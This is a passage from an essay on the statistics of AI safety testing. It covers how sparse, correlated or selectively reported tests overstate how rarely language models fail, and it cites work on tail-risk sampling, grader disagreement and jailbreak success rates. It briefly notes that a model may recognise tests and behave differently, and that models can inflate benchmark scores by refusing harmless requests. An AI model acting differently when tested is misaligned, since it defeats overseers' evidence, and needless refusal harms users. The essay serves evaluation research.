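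Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much trying each request only once can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests to small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

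Sampling on that scale takes a lot of compute, so they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collected responses from it, and corrected for the difference in probability between the two versions. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful response, each appearance of that response counts as a thousandth of a failure. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no failures about 95% of the time.

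This method seems to partly avoid Kaur's limit, because the samples fail more often than the model itself does. But it requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which outside testers rarely have for the leading commercial models. If the unsafe version seldom fails in the way the original does, the estimate will probably be too low. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, too few to confirm probabilities far below 1 in 10,000.

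Angell and colleagues' estimates also depended heavily on wording. They had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, rephrasing raised the estimated probability of a harmful response from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A very low estimate for one phrasing is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond when the next user asks for the same thing in different words. They also used estimates from 30% of the rephrased requests to forecast the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the requests at random, so nearly every request in the second group had closely similar requests in the first.

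In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute a guaranteed lower bound, rather than an estimate, on the chance that a model gives a harmful response to a prompt. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its possible responses form a branching tree, and the probability of any branch is the product of the probabilities along it. Their program searches for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities. Because it may miss some, the true chance of a harmful response could be higher than this total.

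This kind of lower bound can prove that a model is capable of harm, but a developer needs an upper bound to show that harm is rare, and Nazeri and colleagues still get theirs from ordinary sampling. In one of their tests on a small Llama model, the true failure rate could be anywhere between the lower bound of about 4 in 10 million and the upper bound of about 5%. The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time and holds only if the grader's verdicts are correct.

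A newer method needs only the ability to send prompts and read responses. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare failure in steps. If one prompt in ten produces a long response, and one in ten of those produces a very long one, the probability of a very long response is 1 in 100. With more steps, they can estimate much smaller probabilities, because each step starts from prompts similar to the worst ones found so far. They tested the method on ten open models, as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 responses.

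They measured overlong and repetitive output, which can worsen in small steps from one response to the next. A model that refuses every request until it meets one secret phrase would offer no such steps to follow. Their prompts also came from an artificial source, so, as they say, the probabilities don't estimate how often users would see the problem.

A convincing test of these methods would use failures of known frequency. Researchers could build some models that misbehave on one request in a million and others that never do, then ask people who don't know which is which to estimate the rates from a few thousand tests. If the 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, and were narrow enough to tell the two kinds of model apart, developers could trust such estimates for requests from the same source. To show that the methods also work for real users, developers would have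 to publish forecasts before release and let outsiders compare them with the failure rates observed afterward.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also collect evidence from real use while few people are exposed. Jones and colleagues suggest small trial releases and continuous monitoring, and Littlewood and Strigini mention setting looser requirements at the start of a system's life. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a formal version for self-driving cars by Peter Bishop and colleagues. Each period of safe driving raises a cautious estimate of how likely the next period is to be safe, and the operator expands the fleet as that estimate rises.

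Suppose a model fails on average once in 50,000 conversations, and its developer releases it in stages of 10,000, 100,000 and then a million conversations. The first stage would probably pass without a failure. The second would produce about two failures on average, with an 86% chance of at least one, and the developer could then stop and make repairs. If the developer had released the model to everyone at once, about 20 failures would be expected in the first million conversations.

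Releasing a model in stages limits the damage, but it doesn't make the model more likely to be safe. Under the flat prior from the start of this argument, a stage has a 95% chance of passing without a failure if it is 1/19 as long as all the clean use so far. A developer who made every stage this long would need about 135 stages to increase total use a thousandfold. The chance that all of them pass would be 1 in 1,000, the same as if the developer had released the model all at once.

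The method also requires someone to notice the failures, and people who get a model's help with a crime are unlikely to report it. If the developer in the example detects only one failure in ten, the second stage has an 18% chance of raising the alarm. Detailed records matter too. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger. They found that if the records don't show which kind of failure happened, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

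Early users may also differ from later ones, and determined attackers may not target the model until it is popular. When the developer replaces the model, some of the evidence no longer applies, although Salako and Muhammad cite work on how much can carry over if the change is an improvement. If a single failure could kill thousands of people, a small first stage offers little reassurance.

Developers could show that staged release works by publishing, at each stage, an upper bound on the failure rate in the next stage. Across many releases, the actual failure rate in the next stage should exceed a 95% bound no more than about one time in twenty. Developers would also have to plant known failures in the traffic to measure how many their monitoring catches.

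### Evidence from proofs and the development process

The flat prior makes long clean runs look very unlikely, so a third reply is to justify a better prior. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, propose starting with a probability that the software has no dangerous faults. Good development methods and mathematical proofs are meant to eliminate faults, so they are evidence that the software has none, but not direct evidence for a particular failure rate, such as one in a million.

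Software without faults never fails, however long people use it. A program with a 90% chance of having no dangerous faults therefore has at least a 90% chance of never failing dangerously. To get the same assurance for 10,000 uses from a failure rate alone, an engineer would have to show that the program fails dangerously in no more than about 1 in 100,000 uses.

Failure-free use can then raise the figure. Strigini and Povyakalo assume the worst-case failure rate for software that does have faults. A very high rate would already have caused failures, and a very low one would rarely cause them in future, so the worst rate lies in between. Their formula gives the following minimum chances of another failure-free period.

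| Prior chance of no dangerous faults | Next period as long as the past one | Next period ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 2% |
| 10% | 48% | 16% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% |

Taking the worst case matters because assuming that faulty software fails often looks cautious but can make an evaluator confident after few tests. For example, an evaluator might assume an even chance of no faults and, if there are faults, treat every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Faulty software would then fail half the time on average and be very unlikely to pass many tests, so after just 98 passes the evaluator would be 99% sure that the software had no faults.

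This argument is hard to apply to language models because they usually choose each word partly at random, so the chance of a harmful response is rarely exactly zero. Strigini and Povyakalo also allow for a failure rate that is merely close to zero, which would be more plausible. Even then, one observed failure rules out a perfect program and greatly weakens the case for a nearly perfect one. A developer whose earlier models all had jailbreaks would struggle to defend a 50% prior probability that a new model is robust in the worst case.

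Proofs also have limits. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof can contain mistakes, and that even a correct one applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Better proof-checking tools reduce only the first problem. "Harmful response" also has no exact definition that a proof could use. Requirements for the ordinary software around a model are easier to state exactly. For example, the software must never let an AI agent make a payment without a person's approval. Proving that the software meets this requirement would support a claim about payments, but not about what the model might say.

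A developer could also point to its record with earlier products. If every product built with a method has been sound so far, and an evaluator knows nothing else about the method, Laplace's rule of succession puts the prior probability that the next one is sound at 90% after eight products and 99% after 98. This assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for AI models whose training keeps changing. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no good way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

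This reply would succeed if a developer kept its methods stable across many models, tracked each one through long use, and found dangerous flaws in almost none. The equivalent for proofs would be a count of how often "proved" properties later turned out to be false. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting such figures, even for conventional software.

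## Whether many tests amount to many pieces of evidence

The standard formulas for interpreting a record with no failures treat each test as independent, but safety tests often pass or fail together. Benchmark writers reword the same request many times, testers sample several responses to one prompt, and a single grader may mark them all. Ten thousand passes can therefore provide no more information than a few hundred independent ones. In some cases, an evaluator should become less confident as the number of passes grows.

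### What counts as one trial

A trial could be a prompt, one response to a prompt, or a whole red-teaming campaign, and the choice can change the failure rate severalfold. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, for example, covers 328 prompts with five responses to each, and four of the prompts were flagged. Counting each prompt as one trial, Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce a flagged response.

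If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were bad, so the rate per response was 0.24% to 1.2%. Anthropic noted that about half of the responses to one flagged prompt had the problem, so responses to the same prompt tend to fail together. Counting four failures in 1,640 independent trials would put the rate below about 0.6%, which is far more precise than 328 prompts can justify.

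Whether to count prompts or responses as pieces of evidence depends on the claim. Testers need many different prompts to learn how a model will handle requests nobody has sent yet, and sampling the same prompt again helps only a little. But they need many responses to each prompt to learn whether a user can get a harmful answer by pressing the retry button.

Since a red-teaming campaign counts as one trial, the more than 13,000 requests that Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs sent Fable 5.1 amount to two trials. Two campaigns are independent only if the teams work separately and use different methods. If both start from the same published jailbreaks, they will probably miss the same weaknesses.

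### Asking the same question again

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) measured how much a short test can miss. The experiment tested four older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark based on risks named in regulations and company policies. Broadwater first sampled three responses to each prompt at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's responses vary least. All three responses passed in 81.7% of prompt-model pairs.

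Broadwater then sampled up to 100 responses to each prompt. Prompts that had looked safe produced failures "frequently", though Broadwater gives no overall rate. Estimates of a prompt's failure rate stabilized only after about 20 to 50 responses, and models with similar scores on the short test differed by up to a factor of two on the long one. The failures included incoherent answers as well as harmful ones, so these figures overstate the danger.

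A model that fails on a prompt 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three times in a row but a 92% chance of failing at least once in 50 attempts.

Broadwater's short test also gives a rough idea of how closely repeated responses agree. On average, 14.4% of responses failed. If those failures had been spread evenly, only about 63% of the pairings would have had three passes, but 81.7% did. A standard statistical model that fits both figures has a correlation of about 0.8 between responses to the same prompt. At that correlation, three responses give little more information about the overall failure rate than one does. Under the same model, roughly one prompt in six that passes once would fail at least once in the next 99 attempts. This is a guess based on two published averages, and the correlation may be lower at higher temperatures.

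### Effective sample size

Different prompts can also be too much alike. Suppose a benchmark consists of families of similar prompts, with m prompts in each family and a correlation of ρ between the results within a family. If ρ is 0, the prompts are independent. If it is 1, every prompt in a family gives the same result. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

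Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent tests that would provide as much information. With families of 25 prompts and a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of prompts.

The table shows what this does to a clean sheet on 500 prompts in 20 families.

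| Correlation within a family | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 147 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 38 | 3.9% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% |

The upper bounds come from a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from one family to the next. Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the formula for independent tests. With a correlation of 0.1, this shortcut gives a bound of 2.0% instead of 1.2%. It is too pessimistic here because the design effect describes how precisely the tests estimate an average, not how likely they are to catch a failure.

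Adding more rewordings soon stops helping. With 20 families and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size cannot exceed 200, even if each family contains a million prompts. Doubling the number of families doubles that limit. A developer with money for more tests should therefore usually write new kinds of request instead of rewording the old ones.

The design effect accounts only for dependence between tests in the same family. A grader that can't recognise a certain kind of harm affects every family, so the whole benchmark may provide only as much evidence as a single test.

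### When more passes lower confidence

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model a system whose test results can depend on one another. The model has two parameters: the system's failure rate, and the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If the two are equal, the tests are independent. If every failure is followed by another, a test run consists entirely of passes or entirely of failures. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 100 then has a 99% chance of passing every test, whether there are ten or ten million.

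Salako and Zhao ask the evaluator for a few defensible beliefs instead of a complete prior. They then consider every prior that fits those beliefs and report the lowest confidence that any such prior gives. In their main example, three evaluators start out between 60% and 83% sure that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 uses. Each also allows a 5% chance that the tests tend to succeed or fail together.

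As the passes accumulate, each evaluator's worst-case confidence rises to a peak, then falls towards zero. Without the 5% doubt, it would rise towards certainty. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, similarly find that when tests are independent, each extra pass raises the worst-case probability that the software will work without failure in future.

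A small example shows how passes can count against a system. Suppose an evaluator is considering two hypotheses:

- **Independent tests:** The failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The evaluator gives this a probability of 95%.
- **Blind spot:** The failure rate is 1 in 100, but the tests share a blind spot and all pass together with a probability of 0.99. The evaluator gives this a probability of 5%.

If the first hypothesis is right and the system fails once in 10,000 uses, the chance of 10,000 passes in a row is only about 37%. On the blind-spot hypothesis, it is still 99%. After 10,000 passes, the probability of a blind spot has risen from 5% to about 12%. It reaches 50% after about 29,500 passes and 89% after 50,000. By then, a system that failed once in 10,000 uses would almost certainly have failed at least once, so a blind spot is the better explanation.

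In this example, confidence in the low failure rate falls from the start. Salako and Zhao's evaluators, by contrast, become more confident at first because early passes also rule out systems that fail often on independent tests.

Tests may have a blind spot because they are too easy, because the program that generates them never produces the inputs that cause trouble, or because the program that checks the answers misses failures. Dependence in the other direction, where a failure makes the next test more likely to pass, makes almost no difference to an evaluator who has seen only passes.

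### The weight given to a failure rate of zero

The example's conclusion depends heavily on the evaluator ruling out any failure rate below 1 in 10,000. A system that never fails is as likely to produce 50,000 passes as a blind spot is. The next table moves some of the 95% to a failure rate of zero and leaves the blind spot at 5%.

| Prior probability of a zero failure rate | Probability of a blind spot after 10,000 passes | After 50,000 passes | After endless passes |
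|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 89% | 100% |
| 1% | 12% | 75% | 83% |
| 10% | 11% | 32% | 33% |
| 45% | 7% | 10% | 10% |

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find the same thing in a nuclear reactor's protection system that an evaluator is 70% sure has no faults. More passes now never reduce the worst-case confidence, but they can't bring it to certainty either. If θ is the prior probability of no faults, φ is the prior probability that the tests succeed or fail together, and b is the highest acceptable failure rate, the confidence approaches

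θ / (θ + (1 − b)φ).

With θ at 70%, φ at 5% and b at 1 in 10,000, this limit is about 93%. More testing of the same kind would not get the evaluator past it.

This makes the paradox less alarming. A model doesn't need a failure rate of exactly zero to pass every test, since one that fails once in a billion requests would also pass any test of practical size. An evaluator who starts out thinking such low rates are reasonably likely needn't become more suspicious with every pass. That starting assumption may be reasonable for plainly harmful requests sent in a single message, but it is much less reasonable for worst-case robustness.

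If an evaluator can't justify assuming a failure rate near zero, even slight doubt about whether the tests are independent can greatly weaken the evidence they provide. Salako and Zhao consider software that can't be faultless and has passed 100,000 tests. If the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 21,000. If the evaluator allows a 0.35% chance that the tests succeed or fail together, the bound rises to 1 in 10.

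Surprisingly, a few failures can increase the confidence that a long record of passes supports. If a system fails once and then passes, the tests can't all have been bound to give the same result, so a long run of later passes can bring confidence close to certainty. This requires many more tests, and it works only if the evaluator's initial doubts were fairly small. If the evaluator thought clustering at least as likely as the target failure rate, the worst-case confidence after a few isolated failures is zero, however many passes follow.

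Checking for the blind spot directly is a better solution than collecting more passes on the same tests, which cannot lower the probability that a blind spot exists. Suppose testers mix harmful responses into the ones they send to the grader, and a suite with a blind spot has only a 5% chance of catching them all, while a sound one always does. If the grader catches them all, the probability of a blind spot falls from 89% to 28% after 50,000 passes, and from 12% to less than 1% after 10,000.

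### Evidence too good to be true

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar effect outside software. Its example is a Roman pot that came from either Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for British clay gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, except that 1% of pots contain an additive that makes the test come out positive 90% of the time, wherever the pot was made. Five positive results in a row make it about 95% likely that the pot is British. After 20 in a row, the probability drops to about 62%, because a test that is wrong so often should have given some negative results by then.

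The same arithmetic applies to eyewitnesses. Gunn and colleagues take the witnesses' error rates from police line-up experiments. If 1% of line-ups are biased towards the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. If one in 10,000 is biased, ten witnesses who agree are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues think this helps explain a rule in ancient Jewish law that required judges to acquit in a capital case if they voted unanimously to convict.

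Perfect agreement among 20 witnesses is suspicious because honest witnesses often make mistakes. A perfect safety test record isn't suspicious in quite the same way, because a safe model should pass nearly all its tests.

A long record with no flagged responses can be evidence that the grader is passing everything. Suppose a working grader mistakenly flags one safe response in 100. The chance that it would flag none of 1,000 safe responses is about 0.004%. If the grader flags none, someone who initially saw a 1% chance that it was passing everything should become more than 99% sure that it is. Developers who publish only the failures that remain after human review leave out this evidence, so they should also publish the number of responses that the grader originally flagged.

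Gunn and colleagues add that if the test still works a little on pots with the additive, confidence falls at first but eventually rises again, because enough results from a poor test can still settle the question. A grader that catches a few harmful responses of every kind is therefore much better than one that misses one kind entirely.

### Whether varied tests are always better

The usual remedy for dependent tests is to vary them, as Popper advised. According to what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, more diverse evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, distinguish two kinds of variety. Tests can examine different consequences of the hypothesis, or they can be prone to going wrong for different reasons. For an AI model, that could mean trying different kinds of attack or using different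 testers and graders.

The thesis has exceptions. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) assume that an unreliable instrument produces its results at random. In one example, each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive result 20% of the time. Two positive results from one instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 80%, while one positive result from each of two instruments raises it only to 77%. A random instrument would rarely give two positives in a row, so getting two suggests that the instrument is reliable.

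When both results concern the same consequence, one instrument beats two only if

(1 − a)(1 − r) > 1/2,

where r is the chance that an instrument is reliable and a is the chance that an unreliable one gives a positive result. Faulty safety tests are unlikely to meet this condition. A grader that can't recognise harm passes almost everything, so a is close to 1 and the left-hand side is close to zero.

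In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) objected that an unreliable source is more often biased than random. If a biased source always leans the same way, two fully independent sources are always better than one. The variety-of-evidence thesis can still fail when sources are only partly independent, but in Claveau's model this happens only if each source is at least 82% likely to be unreliable.

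Claveau and Grenier kept the assumption of constant bias but let the tests cover different consequences of the hypothesis, and found exceptions even among trustworthy sources. In one example, a source is 75% likely to be reliable and checks for a consequence that occurs a third of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. One positive result raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%. A second positive result from the same source, about a different consequence, lowers it to 67%, because bias becomes the better explanation for two such unlikely events in a row.

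Claveau and Grenier compare tests of one consequence of a hypothesis with tests of two unrelated consequences. The varied tests can do worse only if the chance of a positive result when the hypothesis is true and the chance when it is false add up to less than 1. Safety tests usually don't meet this condition, because a robust model's chance of handling an attack should by itself be close to 1.

An invented case shows how much the variety of tests can matter for a safety record. Suppose a robust model has a 99% chance of being able to resist any given kind of attack, and a model that isn't robust has an 80% chance. A test method has a 75% chance of being sound. An unsound method has a 95% chance of being one that passes every model, and otherwise it fails every model. If an evaluator starts out 50% confident that a model is robust, ten passes should change that confidence as follows.

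| | One kind of attack | Ten kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|
| One test method | 54% | 74% |
| Ten independent methods | 55% | 83% |

Passing ten tests that use different methods but the same kind of attack mostly confirms one fact, that the model resists that kind of attack. Most models that aren't robust also resist it. In this case, varying the attacks provides far more evidence of robustness than varying the methods, and varying both provides the most.

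Neither random results nor constant bias is very realistic. In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes assume that a reliable instrument sometimes errs and that a biased one sometimes gives a negative result. Repeating a test is then better than varying it only if the biased instrument has the lower ratio of false positive rate to true positive rate. A lenient grader that passes every safe response and 60% of harmful ones has a ratio of 0.6. A sound grader that passes 98% of safe responses and 10% of harmful ones has a ratio of about 0.1, so in this case varying the test is better.

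Osimani and Landes report in the abstract of their full article, *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, that the variety-of-evidence thesis fails in a considerably smaller range of cases than in the earlier models. In *Variety of Evidence*, Landes (2018) measures variety using entropy instead, and also finds that the thesis holds in many models but not all.

Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best a rule of thumb. That seems right in general, but the rule works better for safety tests than for most evidence, because broken safety tests tend to pass every model and robust models rarely fail. Developers have less reason to worry about the rule failing than about tests that differ only in name.

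### Measuring how independent the tests are

Nobody can estimate the correlation between tests from a record with no failures. Developers could instead run the same tests on older or weaker models that sometimes fail, and publish the results for each family of prompts. If failures cluster in a few families, the effective sample size is probably small for the new model too. This assumes that the new model's weaknesses follow a similar pattern.

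Comparing the wording of prompts is easier but less informative. Kaur found that prompts within two popular benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to real users' requests. Similar wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that a model that fails on one prompt may fail on the others. Two prompts with no words in common may also exploit the same weakness.

The most useful figure for whole test suites would be how often they miss the same flaws. Suppose two suites each pass 10% of models with a planted flaw and all sound models. If they miss flaws independently, only 1% of flawed models pass both. An evaluator who initially thinks a flaw is 50% likely would then lower that probability to 9% after the first pass and 1% after the second. If 8% of flawed models pass both suites, the second pass lowers the probability only from 9% to 7%. Testing about 100 flawed models would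 usually be enough to tell these cases apart, provided the flaws varied widely.

Developers could test their graders in the same way, by having people and a different AI model regrade a random sample of the responses that the first grader passed. When they sample several responses to each prompt, they could publish how many failed instead of a single verdict.

Kaur proposes a reporting template that covers the unit of trial, exact counts, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation, the effective sample size, an upper bound that allows for clustering, and the share of positive controls that the testers caught. In a preliminary review of nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and tests. None of the nine reported how far the tests depended on one another.

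## Who chooses the tests and which results are reported

Independent tests can still mislead if the developer picks tests that the model will pass, or publishes only the favorable results. A developer usually decides where the requests come from, how many attempts count as one attack, which grader marks the responses and which results go into the system card.

### From test requests to real ones

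A record with no failures limits the failure rate only for requests from the source the testers used. Suppose long conversations make up one in 10,000 test requests but 30% of real use, and a model fails in all of them and only in them. It then fails 0.01% of tests, so it has a 95% chance of passing 520 in a row, yet it fails 30% of the time in use. Kaur points out that the gap between the two rates can be almost any size, because the failures may all lie in requests that testers rarely draw and users send constantly.

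Some assumption has to link the two sources. If no kind of request is more than c times as common in use as in the tests, then

failure rate in use ≤ c × failure rate in tests.

With c at 10, 520 passes with no failures put the failure rate in use below 5.7%, instead of 0.57%. In the example with long conversations, c is 3,000 and the formula gives no useful limit. If the testers leave out some kinds of request altogether, no value of c is large enough, and if those kinds make up 2% of real requests, no number of passes can bring the upper bound below 2%. The formula also assumes that the model responds to a request the same way in testing and in use, which may not be true of a model that recognises tests.

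Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 opening messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations and found that prompts within a benchmark were more than three times as similar to one another as to real users' requests. The gap was about the same whether Kaur compared wording or meaning. The two benchmarks were about as different from each other as from the real messages, so passing both doesn't show how a model handles ordinary use.

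These figures don't show that the benchmarks are bad at what they were designed for. The real messages came from ordinary users, so a benchmark of harmful requests should look different from them. It might still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against, and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the benchmarks.

### Comparing attack success rates

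Developers often cite a falling attack success rate as evidence that a new model is more robust. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for such comparisons. The two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must measure its quantity accurately. They found red-teaming studies that make a mistake similar to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

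Their main example is a study by Huang and colleagues of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. Huang and colleagues reported that an attack called generation exploitation succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, while GCG, an older attack that adds a computer-generated string of characters to the request, succeeded on 31%. But they collected only one response per request for GCG and 392 for generation exploitation, eight at each of 49 settings. A separate program then picked the most harmful-looking of the 392 for the grader. If each try has a 1% chance of drawing out a harmful response, 392 independent tries will succeed at least once about 98% of the time.

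Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. Most of the apparent advantage came from trying repeatedly. In another test, they sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one success for 83% of them. The best of 17 specialised jailbreaks in an earlier study had an 88% success rate on the same model, although the two studies used different graders.

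Some of the benchmark's 160 "harmful" requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven and would not in two. A model can improve its score on such a benchmark by refusing harmless requests.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, add that many comparisons are too noisy to trust. Commonly used test sets contain only 100 to 500 requests. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Researchers often test on fewer requests, sometimes as few as 40, without explaining how they picked them. Small technical choices also change the measured success rate. When Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG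 attack against one Llama model, it succeeded 71% to 85% of the time across reasonable versions of the setup, and 47% of the time when they left out the system prompt.

They also argue for small test sets, which let researchers with little money test ideas quickly. In one study, 50 requests were enough to show that attacks adapted to each model succeed very often. Small tests are therefore good for finding weaknesses, but they don't help a developer show that weaknesses are rare. After 50 passes and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 5.8%.

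### Graders that disagree

A grader can make two equally safe models look different. The attack success rate it reports will average

(share of harmful responses it catches × true rate) + (share of safe responses it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate)).

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that both give a harmful response half the time, and a grader that judges 80% of each system's responses correctly but makes a different mix of errors on each. If it catches 90% of the harmful responses from one system and wrongly flags 30% of the safe ones, it reports a harmful response rate of 60%. If it catches 76% from the other and wrongly flags 16%, it reports 46%. Checking the grader's overall accuracy would not reveal this discrepancy.

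Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If a grader wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses and its errors were independent, it would have about a 98% chance of reporting at least one successful attack among 392 responses from a perfectly safe model.

Beyer and colleagues had two popular graders mark the same 5.27 million responses. The resulting attack success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. They recommend checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence.

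Part of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. They then applied eight graders from this literature to the same 1,040 responses, which two Llama models had given to all 520 AdvBench requests under the GCG attack. The reported success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader.

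All eight graders agreed on 928 of the responses. The 112 they disagreed about included 39 of the 48 that a human annotator counted as harmful, so they disagreed most where it mattered. Two graders even ranked the models in opposite orders:

| Who marked the responses | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

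The HarmBench classifier missed many fake news stories and fake reviews that Llama 3 wrote. OpenAI Moderation, which sees only the response, flagged many of Llama 3's refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons. The HarmBench difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Overall, the HarmBench classifier flagged 27 of the 48 harmful responses. If it flagged the same share of another model's harmful responses, passing all 520 tests would put the upper bound on that model's failure rate at about 1%, instead of 0.57%. The reported rate also depends on the pass mark. With one grader that scored responses from 1 to 5, counting a score of 3 or more as a success gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only a 5 gave 1.3%. Someone who picked the pass mark after seeing both figures could cut the reported rate by more than two-thirds.

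The human labels came from one person, and the models were small and several years old. A much stronger attack, which disables a model's refusals by altering its internals, beat GCG by at least 58 percentage points under all eight graders. The choice of grader is therefore unlikely to hide a very large difference between attacks, but safety claims about current models often depend on small differences.

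### Publishing only the passes

Suppose a flawed model passes each test suite half the time and a sound one passes 95% of the time, with independent results. If a developer names five suites in advance and its model passes them all, the likelihood ratio of flawed to sound is (0.5/0.95)^5, or about 0.04. An evaluator who began at even odds would then put the chance that the model is flawed at about 4%.

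Another developer runs ten test suites, publishes five passes and doesn't mention the rest. The developer can publish this report for any model that passes at least five suites. A flawed model does so 62% of the time and a sound one almost always, so the report lowers the chance of a flaw only from 50% to 38%. Five published passes are weaker evidence the more suites the developer runs.

| Suites run | Chance that a flawed model passes at least five | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a flaw, starting at 50% |
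|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0.04 | 4% |
| 6 | 11% | 0.11 | 10% |
| 8 | 36% | 0.36 | 27% |
| 10 | 62% | 0.62 | 38% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.99 | 50% |

The five published passes are compatible with anywhere from zero to five failures across the ten suites, so the missing results could reverse the conclusion. If the model passed all ten, the full list would give a ratio of 0.0016. Each failure in place of a pass multiplies this ratio by 19, so two failures give 0.59 and five give about 4,000, which makes a flaw almost certain.

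An honest developer also has good reason to disclose how many suites it ran. If it ran only five, but a reader thinks it equally likely that it ran ten and published five passes, the ratio for that reader is 0.37, and the reader's estimate of the chance of a flaw falls to 27% instead of 4%.

Readers usually can't see the counts behind a reported result. Kaur reviewed nine developer reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and only one result in them had exact counts. Missing counts don't show that a developer hid failures, but without them readers can't rule it out. The newest of the nine reports dates from May 2025, so the review is weak evidence about current practice.

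Research papers have similar gaps. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten papers on making AI systems safe. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but only one met the standard for complete reporting, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. The study was a pilot, and Navaie coded the papers alone. With a sample of ten, the true share of papers citing an independent check could be as high as 28%.

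### Naming the tests in advance

Kaur wants developers to preregister their tests, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. Before deciding on a release, developers would publish which harms they will test for, what failure rates they want to detect, how they will choose requests and what result will count as a pass. The psychologist Daniël Lakens argues that preregistration lets outsiders judge a test's severity, meaning how likely it was to expose a false claim. A researcher who runs three independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 14% chance of getting at least one false positive. If the researcher reports only that test, readers who can't see the plan will think the chance was 5%.

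Rubin (2025) argues in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* that preregistration helps less than its supporters believe. Popper's measure of severity depends only on the hypothesis, the result and the background knowledge, not on what the researcher planned or left out. Popper expected researchers to be biased and relied on their rivals to criticise and retest their claims.

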